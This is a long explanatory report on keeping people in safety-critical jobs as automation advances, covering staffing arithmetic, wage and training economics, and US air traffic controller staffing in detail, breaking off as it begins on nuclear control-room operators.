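# Keeping People in Safety-Critical Jobs During Rapid Automation

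## Which jobs are kept human, and why people leave them

A safety-critical role is a job in which an error or an absence can directly cause death, injury or major damage. Examples include air traffic controllers, reactor operators, nurses, train drivers and the inspectors who check other people's work. Automation has changed most of these jobs and may end some of them. Until it does, people have to fill them, because a half-staffed control room is dangerous even if it may be automated in ten years. But years before automation arrives, employers hesitate to train people they may not need, and young people become reluctant to enter work that may not last.

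### Law, safety case and machine ability

A job can stay human because the law requires a person, because the safety case depends on one, or because no machine can yet do the work. A safety case is the documented argument an operator uses to show a regulator that a plant, railway or aircraft is safe enough to run. Different bodies can end each of these three reasons, on different dates, but people tend to treat them as one when they say that a job "needs a human".

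Trucking is an example of a job kept human by law. California banned driverless trucks weighing more than 10,000 pounds for about a decade, and UC ITS's *Autonomous Trucking*, a white paper from the University of California's transport research institute, describes the state as it considered lifting the ban. Texas had meanwhile become the centre of driverless-truck testing, according to FreightWaves' *California’s long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end*. The two states could regulate the same truck differently because there were no blanket federal rules for autonomous vehicles. A legislature or an agency can change a requirement like California's, and the change may move the human job somewhere else. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that, under California's proposed rules, remote drivers and remote assistants would still have to meet the licensing and working-hours rules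 for commercial drivers.

Whether a safety case needs a person depends largely on time. Bainbridge (1983) points out in *Ironies of Automation* that an operator can shut a process down by hand if it can wait several minutes while they work out what is happening. A pressurised water reactor can fail within seconds, so only a reliable automatic response is fast enough. An aircraft cannot be shut down in flight, so a person or an automatic system has to stabilise it. An operator who is kept because there are a few minutes to respond stays in the job until engineers build a system that can respond instead and the regulator accepts a new safety argument, which can be long after the system first works.

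Whether a machine takes over a job depends partly on cost. Bainbridge notes that some modes of operation are not worth automating at the price the product fetches. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) note that in high-consequence work, the expense of monitoring and assuring an AI agent may make a human the cheaper choice. A job kept human for this reason could be automated if checking the machine became cheaper, even if the machine itself did not improve.

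Which reason lapses first matters to the people in the job. If the machine can do the work before the law changes, only a statute protects them, and the legislature could repeal it in any session. If the law changes first, the employer may lawfully run without a person but cannot yet show that doing so is safe. Often the machine takes over the routine work while the safety case still requires a person for rare failures, which creates its own staffing problem.

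### The staffing arithmetic

The number of qualified staff next year equals this year's number, minus those who leave, plus the recruits who complete training. Attrition is the share of the workforce that leaves in a year for any reason, including retirement and failed training. Training loss means recruits who leave or fail before they qualify.

A hypothetical service has 1,000 qualified staff, and training a recruit takes three years. Each year 5% of the qualified staff leave and 50 recruits qualify, so the number holds steady. Then annual attrition among the qualified staff rises to 8%.

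| Year | Qualified at start | Leavers | Newly qualified | Qualified at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 80 | 50 | 970 |
| 2 | 970 | 78 | 50 | 942 |
| 3 | 942 | 75 | 50 | 917 |

Even if the employer doubles its intake on the day attrition rises, it cannot prevent this decline, because nobody from the larger intake qualifies before the end of the third year. Recovery is also slow. Keeping staff at 1,000 with 8% annual attrition takes 80 newly qualified people a year, or 120 entrants if a third of trainees drop out or fail. With 80 qualifying every year from then on, the shortfall of 83 shrinks by only 8% a year, and about half of it remains eight years later.

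If the employer does nothing, the workforce shrinks towards 625, the level at which 8% attrition equals 50 people. An employer who expects machines to cut the need to 800 might find this convenient, since attrition would bring the number there in about nine years with no redundancies. But if the machines come late, the service will be short of people who take three years to train, and the workforce will keep shrinking after it reaches 800.

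Some services cannot run short even for a day, because a minimum-staffing rule (a law or regulation) sets how many qualified people must be present on each shift. When people leave, the remaining staff have to cover their hours. If 917 people cover a rota designed for 1,000, each works 9% more, and a 40-hour week becomes nearly 44 hours. These jobs already involve night and weekend shifts. Some staff welcome the extra money, but for others the overtime is a reason to resign, and each resignation over it leaves the remaining staff with more to cover.

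Retirement rules can cause a wave of departures even when morale hasn't changed. Suppose a service has 1,000 staff, who all retire after 25 years. If their ages are evenly spread, 40 retire each year. But if the service hired 500 of them within five years, 100 a year will retire during the five-year period that starts 25 years after that hiring began. The employer could have predicted this from its own records. An average attrition rate doesn't show it, so planners also need the age distribution.

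### Pay elsewhere

The most common reason for leaving is a better-paid job, and there is an old argument that other jobs become more attractive as the rest of the economy automates. In *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, Baumol (1967) separated activities where output per hour rises steadily from those where it hardly can. The difference is whether labour is only a means to the product or is itself the product. People buying an air conditioner don't care how many hours went into it, but a half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour, and critics would object if they sped it up. A nurse's night shift on a ward is like the quintet, at least while a rule fixes how many nurses must be there.

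In the model, productivity in the progressive sector grows at a rate *r*, and so do wages in both sectors, because workers can move between them. Cost per unit in the progressive sector stays flat because output per worker rises as fast as wages. In the other sector, output per worker stays the same, so cost per unit rises at *r* without limit, even with good management. At 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years.

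Buyers of most services buy less when prices rise, and Baumol expected some services to become luxuries or vanish. A minimum-staffing rule removes that option. The service must keep its staff and pay them close to what they could earn elsewhere, so its wage bill grows. Baumol allowed that wages in one activity can lag for a while, but not indefinitely, unless the activity is "in process of disappearing altogether". Workers who already doubt the future of their job may take lagging pay as a sign that it is disappearing.

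Public pay scales do fall behind outside wages, mostly for administrative reasons. Governments set them in advance and for whole grades of staff at once, so a raise for one scarce occupation leads everyone else on the grade to ask for one too. The raise also produces no visible extra output. Baumol described reform mayors who took office expecting to find waste and instead found a deficit they could not explain. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) note in *Managing the Human Fallback* that salary bands and internal-equity norms also keep firms from simply outbidding a rival for a worker. A public pay scale that rises 1% a year while outside wages rise 2% is 9% behind after a decade.

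The argument is weaker under rapid automation because it depends on workers in the progressive sector receiving their share of the productivity gains. If automation cuts hiring there, outside offers get worse and legally protected jobs become more attractive. The outcome will differ by occupation, because a reactor operator and a nurse have different alternatives.

### What automation leaves of the job

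Bainbridge, a psychologist then at University College London, wrote about process plants, with examples from the cockpit. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable automate every task they can. Operators are left with an arbitrary collection of tasks, and nobody has thought much about how to support them in doing those tasks. Their main duties are watching the automatic system and taking over when it goes wrong.

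Taking over from automation requires skills that the job no longer exercises. A practised operator moves a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions. One who has only watched for months overshoots, sets the process oscillating, and then cannot tell whether odd readings come from the fault or from their own poor control. Knowledge of the plant also fades without use. An operator who only monitors also lacks a current picture of what the plant is doing. Operators who ran plants by hand used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build one. Manual control is needed mostly when something has already failed, so the operator who takes over needs more than average skill.

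Watching is no easier, because even highly motivated people can pay effective attention for only about half an hour to a display on which little happens, according to laboratory studies of vigilance cited by Bainbridge. Alarms can alert the operator to problems, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Requiring the operator to keep a log does not ensure attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

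Bainbridge writes that the operator's job becomes "very boring but very responsible", with no chance to acquire or keep the abilities that the responsibility requires. At one automated plant, managers had to be present on the night shift because operators otherwise switched the process to manual. Skill also gives workers status, both inside and outside the workplace. Deskilling is the loss of the ability to do a task unaided after a machine takes over the routine part. Bainbridge writes that deskilled workers insist on high pay as the last symbol of a status that the job's content no longer supports. The employer is then paying wages that look too high for people who mostly watch screens, but the staff would take a pay cut as an insult.

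*Ironies of Automation* also argues that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training, because daily work no longer provides any practice. Bainbridge suggested some hands-on control in every shift or, if that seemed unrealistic, practice on simulators. The first people to monitor an automated plant had usually run it by hand, so the system relied on skills that their successors would never have. An organisation's skill reserve, meaning its staff's ability to do the work unaided when the automated system fails, can therefore shrink with every retirement even if the headcount stays level.

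This argument rests on laboratory work and plant observation. It includes no figures on resignations, and the night-shift story concerns a single plant. Even so, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three technology-dependent fields some thirty years later, found that the same ironies remained and new ones had appeared, although technology had become faster and more reliable. Later studies measured skill loss in endoscopists and pilots. Singh and colleagues link dull work to leaving by arguing that a job that routes most of its work to AI builds little skill, so a worker who can move has reason to prefer one that builds more.

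### The career horizon

A person choosing whether to train also has to guess the career horizon, meaning how long the job will exist and pay what it does now. A worked example shows how much the choice depends on this guess. A trainee gives up $20,000 at the start of each of three years, and from the fourth year the job pays $30,000 a year more than the alternative. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the training costs about $57,000 in today's terms.

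The example assumes that the trainee bears the whole training cost, even if the job disappears halfway through training. It also assumes that the worker never retires and earns the full $30,000 premium until the job is abolished, then returns to ordinary pay.

| Yearly chance that the job is abolished | Present value of the $30,000 premium | Premium at which training breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $544,000 | $3,200 |
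| 5% | $233,000 | $7,400 |
| 15% | $84,000 | $21,000 |
| 25% | $38,000 | $45,000 |

Training still pays at 15% a year, but not at 25% unless the premium rises by half. With a $30,000 premium, training breaks even at just under 20% a year. Leaving out retirement makes the figure in the first row too high; assuming a thirty-year career would lower it to about $418,000. It makes almost no difference to the last two rows, where few people expect the job to last until they retire.

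Much of the damage happens before the trainee earns anything. At a 25% yearly risk, the job has only a 42% chance of still existing by the time the trainee qualifies. Shortening training from three years to one would help considerably, leaving a gain of $75,000 against a cost of $20,000 at the same risk. An employer could also help by guaranteeing to pay the premium for three years after qualification, whether or not the job still existed. That guarantee alone would be worth about $74,000.

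*End of the Road?* (Salman, 2025), a study of truck drivers facing autonomous vehicles, models how people already in the job decide whether to leave. It values the current job at its wage divided by the sum of the interest rate and the yearly risk of displacement. The driver compares that with the alternative wage divided by the interest rate alone, minus the cost of switching. At 5% interest, a 5% yearly risk halves the value of the current job. New entrants have no switching cost, so a shorter expected career should reduce recruitment before it causes experienced workers to leave.

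*Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) models an occupation that everyone expects to collapse at some unknown date. Young people avoid entering it, so fewer workers remain and the wage rises until it compensates the marginal entrant for the risk. This extra pay is the obsolescence rent. Older workers have few working years left to lose, so the higher wage appeals to them and may even draw some in. The historical record roughly matches this pattern.

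The main test concerns teamsters, the men who drove horse-drawn wagons, when motor trucks were clearly coming but nobody knew how soon. By the paper's count, there were 422,000 teamsters in 1910, 351,000 in 1920 and 178,000 in 1930. Linked census records show that men who were 20 in 1910 entered the trade over the next ten years at about 66% of the previous decade's rate, while the oldest men entered at a higher rate than before. Teamsters' union wages rose 8.1% relative to comparable trades by 1919, then dropped 19.8% in one year.

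The wage rise is the weaker part of this evidence. It is only marginally significant, and the First World War may have raised demand for haulage, though Cavounidis and colleagues reply that rail freight was roughly flat over those years. The arrival of older men is harder to explain in other ways. Any declining trade ages as young people stay out and older workers remain, but older men have no reason to join unless the pay has become worth taking for a few years. The researchers also find a fainter version of the pattern in recent American data. Between 2005 and 2019, occupations that forecasters had rated certain to be computerised grew about 3.5% a year more slowly than those rated safe, yet their weekly earnings rose about 0.4% a year faster.

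Salman adds evidence from people who had only heard about driverless vehicles. In New York State, the share of people holding commercial driving licences fell more in areas with many Facebook friendships to places where driverless taxis operated. An increase of one standard deviation in these ties was associated with a fall of about 9%, and the fall was larger among young people. There was no similar fall among bus and local delivery drivers. The remaining truckers worked longer hours. The study measures exposure to robotaxis rather than driverless trucks, and it infers drivers' beliefs from their behaviour, but the fall in licences came before driverless trucks were widely used. Salman also suggests that the process may reinforce itself, since a shortage of drivers makes them cost more to employ, which gives firms another reason to automate.

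In an open market, wages rise in a trade that is expected to disappear. This obsolescence rent keeps the trade staffed, though with fewer and older people. Safety-critical roles often can't adjust this way. A fixed pay scale stops wages from rising, and a minimum-staffing rule stops the service from running with fewer people, so posts go unfilled and the remaining staff work overtime. An age limit on recruits, where there is one, also shuts out older entrants.

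### Who pays for the training

The example above charged the trainee for the whole cost of training. *Investment in Human Capital* (Becker, 1962) explains why we might expect this. It distinguishes general training, which is useful to many employers, from specific training, which is useful mainly to the employer that provides it. A doctor trained at one hospital is worth as much to another, so the first hospital must pay the full market wage after training or lose the doctor to one that will. Either way, it can't recover what it spent. A firm in a competitive market will therefore provide general training only if the trainee covers the cost, normally by accepting low pay while learning. In Becker's notation, the trainee's wage is *MP − C*, where *MP* is what the trainee could have produced and *C* is the cost of the training.

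Becker argues that workers have a strong incentive to pay for their own training because they keep the skill, so the risk of rivals poaching them need not stop firms from training them. That incentive depends on the return, which he says is higher when the activity lasts longer and lower when skills become obsolete faster. If expected careers become so short that trainees will no longer pay, someone else must pay or the training will stop.

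Becker uses the American military around 1960 as a cautionary example of an employer that pays for training. It bore most of the cost of training pilots and mechanics, then paid them less than civilian employers did. Recruits came readily for the first term, but the more useful their skills were in civilian life, the less often they re-enlisted. Well over 90% of American airline pilots had received much of their training in the military. A public service that trains controllers or nurses for free but keeps them on a lagging pay scale is in much the same position.

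Employers do pay for some portable training, although the strict theory rules this out. Acemoglu and Pischke's *Beyond Becker* (1999) attributes this to imperfect labour markets. When training raises a worker's output by more than it raises the wage other employers will offer, the firm keeps the difference and can afford to train. Compressed pay scales can have this effect if rivals are bound by similar scales. A hospital that competes with better-paying agencies, or a regulator that competes with the industry it inspects, lacks that protection.

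Specific training, such as learning one plant's controls, is worth little elsewhere, so other employers are less likely to bid away a worker who has it. Becker expected the employer and worker to share both the cost of this training and the return. The employer then loses part of its investment if the worker quits, as the worker does if the employer closes the post. When workers expect the plant to shut, they have little reason to accept lower pay while learning something they won't be able to use afterward. The employer therefore has to pay more of the cost, with fewer years left to recover it.

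## Air traffic controllers in the United States

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays to train air traffic controllers for work that hardly any other American employer can offer them. Contractors employ about 1,400 controllers at small airports and the armed forces have their own, but the FAA runs the country's large civilian facilities. Most of what a controller learns is therefore what Becker calls specific training, and the employers most likely to compete for controllers are abroad. *'One of the highest-stress occupations'* (John, 2026) reports that employers from Australia to Qatar recruit internationally, while the FAA may hire only US citizens. Few controllers resign, though, and the FAA loses more people before they qualify than after.

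### The job and the way into it

Controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart in the air and on the ground. They work in 313 FAA facilities. Tower controllers handle take-offs, landings and taxiing. Approach controllers handle climbs and descents around a city, and controllers at 21 en route centres handle aircraft at cruising altitude. Each facility divides its work into positions, such as ground control or departures. Controllers take turns on a position, usually for no more than two hours at a time. When a facility has too few qualified controllers, the FAA delays flights to keep traffic safe.

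Recruits must be under 31, and controllers usually have to retire at 56. They can draw a full pension at 50 with 20 years' service, or at any age with 25. Recruits normally spend three to five months at the FAA Academy in Oklahoma City, then train under supervision at one facility, learning its positions one at a time. A large tower with approach control may have twelve positions. Trainees can work alone on any position they have passed, but become certified professional controllers only when they have passed them all. A certified controller who moves to another facility has to qualify again there, which typically takes a year and a half.

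The FAA allows two to three years for all this. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, found in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Imperative* (2025) that large facilities often take longer. They estimated an average of at least 4.8 years from the provisional job offer for en route centres. The average for the largest terminals was 5.5 years, because most of their controllers have to certify at a smaller facility first. A controller who qualifies at one of those terminals at the end of 2026 would have received a job offer in 2021, when the FAA had cut its hiring goal to 500.

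The FAA has plenty of applicants. More than 16,450 people answered its advertisements in fiscal 2024, which began in October 2023, and it hired 1,811. If young people expect computers to take over the job, that belief has not yet left the FAA short of applicants.

### From the 1981 strike to the shortage

In August 1981 the controllers' union called a strike, which was illegal for federal employees, and President Ronald Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 controllers who refused to return to work. The FAA quickly hired replacements, many of them close in age. The FAA reports in *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2025* that almost 1,900 controllers were 46 or 47 years old in September 2006, and that retirements peaked in 2007, about 25 years after the hiring. By the end of 2024, only three controllers hired before 1984 remained.

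The FAA hired in anticipation of that wave. The present shortage began later, when hiring was repeatedly interrupted. In 2013 automatic federal spending cuts led to a hiring freeze that ran into the first three months of fiscal 2014. The FAA then hurriedly changed its recruitment process. It already had 2,000 applicants, and it made those who had passed the screening test apply again. Seven months after the new advertisement, only a tenth of the intended class had started at the Academy, and the FAA cancelled classes it could not fill. Between 2013 and 2015 it hired 1,362 fewer people than its goals required.

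Hiring recovered in 2017 and 2018, when the FAA took on about as many recruits as the Academy could teach. A 35-day government shutdown that began in December 2018 led the FAA to cut its 2019 hiring goal by about 1,100. During the pandemic, the agency closed the Academy for four months, let some instructors go, reduced class sizes by up to half, and paused training at facilities for up to two years.

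From 2013 to 2023, the FAA hired about two-thirds of the people its traditional staffing model called for, and the workforce fell from 15,211 to 13,448. The National Academies found that the FAA had forecast attrition to within 2% in the years they checked, so controllers were leaving at about the rate the agency expected, but it hired too few people to replace them. Outside events explain much of the hiring shortfall, but not all of it. Until the pandemic, the FAA's ten-year plans treated a workforce of 14,000 to 14,500 as about right, and only the plans for 2023 and 2024 set out to reverse the decline.

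Hiring has since picked up. The FAA hired 2,028 trainees in 2025, after raising Academy pay by nearly 30%, and 2,235 in 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Reports Record Controller Trainee Hiring*). But when government funding lapsed again at the start of fiscal 2026, some candidates turned down jobs and some trainees left, even though the Academy stayed open.

### Where the losses fall

In *The Air Traffic Controller Workforce Plan 2026*, the FAA forecasts that it will lose 1,711 people from the controller workforce in 2026.

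| Reason for loss | Forecast for 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Academy attrition | 743 | 43% |
| Losses in later training | 208 | 12% |
| Retirement | 215 | 13% |
| Promotion | 212 | 12% |
| Other transfers | 168 | 10% |
| Resignation, removal or death | 165 | 10% |

Training losses make up more than half of the losses. Promotions and transfers account for another 380, mostly to supervisory or support jobs inside the FAA. The remaining 380 are certified controllers who retire, resign, die or lose their jobs, about 3.5% of the roughly 10,700 the agency had at the start of the year. The hypothetical service in the staffing arithmetic above lost a larger share even in its good years.

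The FAA plans to hire 6,900 people in the three years to 2028, but it expects the number of certified controllers to rise by only 618. Over the same period, it expects to lose 2,923 people in training and 2,384 certified controllers for all reasons. Many of the remaining recruits will still be in training in 2028.

If the FAA cut Academy attrition by a quarter, it would keep about 186 more trainees a year, nearly as many as it loses to retirement. But retention payments work only on people who can choose whether to stay, and the FAA attributes Academy attrition mainly to new hires failing the course. If the Academy passed weaker students, they would either fail later at a facility, at greater cost, or end up handling traffic they cannot manage. Money can help if it is spent on better screening, more simulator time or more instructors. The FAA cites a 2021 study in which tower simulators cut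 the time to certify by up to 27%.

The National Academies identified the shortage of people willing to teach as the main limit on controller training. Most instructors are former controllers. The FAA believes it has solved the shortage at its Academy, but it still struggles to find instructors for facilities in expensive cities. Paying a retiring controller to teach at one of those facilities may do more for staffing than paying the same person to keep directing traffic.

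Controllers are also unevenly distributed across facilities. About 30% of facilities are staffed more than 10% below the FAA's traditional target, and about 30% are more than 10% above it. Nineteen of the largest facilities, about 6% of the total, have fallen 15% below the target and account for 40% of all delays. Terminals overstaffed by more than 15% employ at least 1,700 trained people, some of whom could requalify at a busier terminal in about eighteen months, compared with 5.5 years for a new recruit. However, of the 218 controllers who transfer out of overstaffed facilities in an average year, only 45 go to seriously understaffed ones.

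The National Academies recommended larger incentives for such moves. These figures suggest that would be the best use of additional money, at least for terminals, since no en route centre has a comparable surplus. The FAA's plan puts more emphasis on restricting transfers. The agency says it must limit those that set off further rounds of retraining, and it blames the present transfer process for keeping it from healthy staffing. Blocking transfers costs less than paying for them, but it gives controllers stuck in a city where they don't want to live another reason to retire as soon as they can.

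### Paying controllers not to retire

In 2025 the FAA began paying controllers to stay after they became eligible to retire. Almost 400 certified controllers and operations supervisors took the payment, at a cost of about $12.3 million, or roughly $31,000 each. For 2026 the agency expects almost 500 people to be eligible and the cost to reach $15.5 million.

The FAA credits the payment with retaining nearly 400 controllers in the plan's summary, but in a later chapter it says only that almost 400 people "took advantage of" the payment. The second claim is weaker because controllers who already planned to stay would also take the money, and only 24% of controllers retire in the first year they can.

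The payment may have changed very few decisions about whether to retire. At the end of 2024, 463 controllers were eligible to retire, and the FAA expected another 143 to become eligible during 2025, for a total of 606. Based on past retirement patterns, it forecast 178 retirements that year. That would have left about 430 eligible controllers at work at the end of 2025 even without the payment, more than the number who took it. The comparison is rough because the recipients include supervisors and the 606 may not.

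Similarly, retirements were slightly above forecast in 2025, the year the payment began. The FAA now expects 215 in 2026, up from the 190 it expected a year earlier. Perhaps the payment started too late in the year to affect retirements, or perhaps more people would have retired without it. Total losses in 2025 were 1,460, below the forecast of 1,594, but retirements cannot have been the reason.

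The cost of each additional controller depends on the share of recipients who stayed because of the money. If half did, each one cost about $62,000 for the year on top of salary. If only one in five did, the cost was about $155,000, more than the $148,000 that John gives as controllers' median pay. The FAA could estimate this share by offering the payment at some facilities a year before others and comparing retirements. It could also restrict the payment to understaffed sites, where an extra year from an experienced controller may be worth even a high cost.

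At most, the payment delays a controller's departure. Of the 463 controllers eligible at the end of 2024, 219 were due to reach the mandatory retirement age within three years. The payment can help keep positions filled while trainees certify, much as payments at closing nuclear plants help keep staff until a known date.

The FAA also offered some staff an incentive to leave, but excluded controllers and other safety-critical employees. Katz (2025) reported in *The Trump administration is staffing up parts of FAA* that more than 2,700 employees had asked to take the offer by May 2025.

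### Overtime and fatigue

The FAA spends far more on overtime than on retention. Controller overtime cost $53 million in 2013 and made up 1.7% of hours. By 2025 it cost $259 million, about 21 times as much as the retention payment, and made up 7.3% of hours. The FAA writes that recent levels "far exceed any reasonable use of mandatory overtime" and that chronic overtime leads to fatigue, burnout and eventually departures.

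The data show little evidence of the last step in that argument. In 2024, with overtime at 7.1%, the FAA lost 149 certified controllers, about 1.4% of the total, to resignation, removal and death combined. Many probably stay for the pension, since a controller who quits at 40 gives up the chance to retire early on full terms. Overtime may still cause harm by leading controllers to retire sooner or by leaving tired people in charge of traffic.

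A National Academies committee found heavy overtime even at facilities that met or exceeded their staffing targets, and suspected poor scheduling. Between 2010 and 2024, the workforce shrank by 13% while traffic grew by 4%, yet the average controller worked 4% fewer regular hours and spent 4% less time handling traffic. The committee called these trends "perplexing" and urged the FAA to find the cause.

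Shift schedules are another source of fatigue. Most facilities have used backward rotation, in which each shift starts earlier than the last and the final one starts around midnight. Many controllers like this schedule, which compresses the working week and leaves at least 80 hours free before the next one, but it allows too little sleep before the midnight shift. In 2024, an expert panel that the FAA had convened after a series of close calls recommended abolishing it. The FAA ordered longer rests between shifts and planned to end backward rotation in 2026. These changes should make controllers less tired, but losing the schedule also makes the job less attractive to those who like it.

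Public safety data are not enough to determine how much harm the shortage has done. The National Academies reported that en route centres recorded 8.59 losses of standard separation per million operations in 2023, 17% below the 2017 to 2019 average. The rate of serious runway incursions was close to its pre-pandemic level. The committee declined to conclude that safety had been maintained, because the FAA has confidential reports that would show more, and because nobody had done the research needed to separate the effects of short staffing from those of bad schedules.

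### How the target fell by 2,070

In May 2026 the FAA lowered the number of controllers it says it needs from 14,633 to 12,563. Most of the cut comes from a change in the availability factor, the number of controllers a facility must employ for each one it needs on a busy day. Controllers take leave, train and attend meetings, so the factor is well above one. It equals paid hours divided by the hours left for traffic, multiplied by 7/5 because facilities operate seven days a week and controllers work five.

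Before 2026, the FAA had two competing models for estimating how many controllers it needed. Its operations staff had built one with the National Air Traffic Controllers Association (NATCA), the controllers' union, and its finance office used the other.

| Hours per controller per year | Joint FAA–union model | FAA finance model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid hours | 2,087 | 2,087 |
| Training, meetings and other duties | 336 | 128 |
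| Leave | 384 | 357 |
| Left for traffic | 1,367 | 1,602 |
| **Availability factor** | **2.14** | **1.82** |

The new plan uses 1.87. The National Academies confirm that the old target of 14,633 came from the joint model and its factor of 2.14, which implies a need for 6,838 controllers on a busy day. Dividing the new target by 1.87 gives 6,718. The estimate of daily need has barely changed. With the old factor the new target would have been

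12,563 × 2.14 ÷ 1.87 ≈ 14,377,

so the change of factor explains about 1,814 of the 2,070 posts removed, or 88%.

The finance office's target for 2024 was 12,242, at a factor of 1.82. Raising that factor to 1.87 produces 12,578, only 15 more than the target the FAA adopted. Such conversions are approximate because at 38% of facilities the finance model's 2024 target came from a separate rule that does not use the factor. In effect, the agency dropped the joint model and returned to its own, with a slightly larger allowance for time away from traffic. By this arithmetic, the change of model accounts for nearly all of the reduction, although AVweb's *FAA Lowers Controller Staffing Target* attributes it to automated scheduling, simulators and artificial intelligence.

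Whether 1.87 is right depends on how much time controllers spend, or should spend, on other duties. The finance office started from the 200 hours a year recorded on timesheets and assumed that 72 of them could be done in quiet periods. The joint model added hours that FAA orders and union agreements require but timesheets leave out, and allowed separate time for all of them. The National Academies thought 200 hours was probably too low and 336 probably too high. They could not validate either model against safety results, and recommended keeping the finance model as a baseline, with structured advice from facility managers. A factor of 1.87 leaves about 1,562 hours for traffic, so the FAA conceded roughly 40 of the 235 hours in dispute.

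NATCA rejects the whole approach, and in *National Academies of Sciences Report Doubles Down on Failed Controller Staffing Model* (2025) it called the finance model the root cause of the staffing crisis. In a 2024 statement, the union had already argued that the model uses data on how facilities covered their positions in the past and is based on the assumption that this coverage was enough. A facility that was short-staffed last year would then appear to need few people next year.

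That objection is only partly right. The finance model estimates the positions a facility must open from its traffic and the time each task takes, although the task times date from 2008 to 2015. The joint model also checks its survey answers against past coverage. The union's objection to the availability factor is stronger, because timesheets can't record training that never took place. Managers and controllers told the National Academies that some facilities had skipped or rushed training.

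The hiring record weakens NATCA's account of the root cause. The FAA hired only two-thirds of the people needed under the lower model, so a higher target would not have filled the posts. The joint target is also open to question, because it rose from 13,014 to 14,633 in 2023 and nobody explained the increase to the National Academies' committee. But Daleo reports in *ATCs Left Out of FAA Staffing Model Change, Union Says* that NATCA had no say in the FAA's change, which is a poor start for a plan that needs controllers to accept new schedules.

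The effect is clearest at the radar facility that handles approaches to New York, which had 113 certified controllers in September 2024 and 112 a year later. Its staffing target fell from 226 to 160, so staffing rose from 50% to 70% of that target even though the facility had one fewer controller. *FAA Extends Northeast ATC Staffing Relief* (Ryan, 2026) reports that shortages were still disrupting several major airports in June 2026 and that the FAA extended its relief measures for the region.

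The FAA will also start counting trainees as fractions of a certified controller, according to the work they can do, as the National Academies first recommended in 2014. The National Academies calculated that the Austin tower's 32.8 certified controllers and 9.2 trainees in 2024 were equivalent to 36.8 certified controllers. This is a fairer measure of current capacity, but it could tempt managers to keep trainees on positions they already know instead of training them on new ones.

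The lower target has not reduced hiring. The FAA kept its goals of 2,200, 2,300 and 2,400 recruits for 2026, 2027 and 2028. By the end of 2028 it expects to have 12,372 controllers who are certified or requalifying after a move, which is 191 short of the new target and 2,261 short of the old one. Measured against the new target, the shortage would look almost over to a legislature deciding whether to keep funding the hiring drive.

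### A fifth hour on position

The FAA also wants controllers to spend more of each shift on position. They averaged 4.01 hours on position per eight-hour shift in 2025, down from 4.68 in 2008. They spent another 1.2 hours on other duties and 2.3 hours available but unassigned, not counting an hour for meals and breaks. The agency argues that better scheduling could raise time on position to five hours, about a quarter more, and so meet its staffing targets with its current workforce. On paper, 11,000 controllers would then do the work of 13,750.

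Scheduling software would probably help somewhat, since local managers still draw up schedules by hand. The FAA acquired such software and began testing it with NATCA in 2012, but never put it into general use.

However, five hours is the FAA's own ceiling. The finance model adds staff wherever the annual average would otherwise exceed five hours per controller. Facility averages in 2024 ranged from 2.98 to 5.08 hours, so the plan would have controllers nationwide average about as many hours as those at the most heavily loaded facilities.

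Traffic is also uneven, and controllers' spare hours on quiet days cannot cover positions on busy ones. The Anchorage en route centre and the Miami tower have similar staffing targets, 92 and 98, because their busy days are similar, but Miami handles almost three times as many operations over a year. Better schedules can move shifts closer to the peaks, but Anchorage will still have more slack than Miami. Controllers also use some of the time that looks idle to train newcomers, or would if their facility were not short-staffed. Cutting into that time could raise output this year but slow certification for several years after.

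### AI in the airspace, and the complaints of 2026

None of the new tools in the FAA's workforce plan takes over the job of keeping aircraft separated. Electronic flight strips and text messages between controllers and pilots are meant to reduce workload. Artificial intelligence is used earlier, in models that simulate the airspace well before the day of departure and help balance demand where capacity is tight. In September 2026, the FAA introduced an $875 million programme for AI in the airspace.

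Planning of this kind could affect staffing more than its modest role suggests. The FAA's model bases staffing on a day busier than 90% of days, so smoothing peaks in traffic would lower the number of controllers needed even if total traffic grew. For now, the agency expects the number of controllers and trainees to grow from 14,832 in September 2025 to 16,425 in 2028. Its 2026 workforce plan stops there, while the 2024 plan ran to 2033. A recruit who starts in 2026 might not certify at a large terminal until 2031, and would need to work until about 2051 to earn a pension based on 25 years of service.

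Controllers' complaints in 2026 were about more immediate problems. In August the FAA moved to fire two controllers after a deadly crash at LaGuardia airport in New York. *What to know about FAA moves to fire two controllers* (Larson, Robbins and Rose, 2026) describes the wider argument this started about staffing, safety and the "early shove", controllers' slang for leaving before a shift ends. In September more than 400 people who identified themselves as FAA controllers told the Washington Examiner that the system was at breaking point, and criticised their union as well as their employer (Giaritelli, 2026, *Hundreds of air traffic controllers come out against FAA and NATCA*). They chose to come forward, so they may not be typical, and 400 is under 4% of certified controllers.

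The fifth hour will be hard to get because of the early shove, the practice of letting controllers go home before their shift ends. The FAA counts unassigned time at the end of a shift as spare capacity, but going home early may help make the job bearable for controllers on compulsory overtime. If the agency takes that hour back, it may have to offer something in return to keep more eligible controllers from retiring.

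## Control-room operators at nuclear plants

American nuclear plants have less freedom in staffing than the FAA, which sets its own target for air traffic controllers and delays flights when a facility is short of them. A federal rule fixes the minimum number of licensed operators on every shift at a nuclear plant. Each licence takes one to two years to earn and is valid at only one plant. An operator who spends a few months away from the controls has to requalify under supervision before operating them again.

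### The licence

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, licenses operators and senior operators. An operator may handle the controls that directly change the reactor's power or the rate of its chain reaction, and a senior operator may also direct other operators. Together they start up and shut down the reactor, adjust its power, interpret alarms, and run the cooling and emergency systems. They may also have to decide whether to activate the plant's emergency plan.

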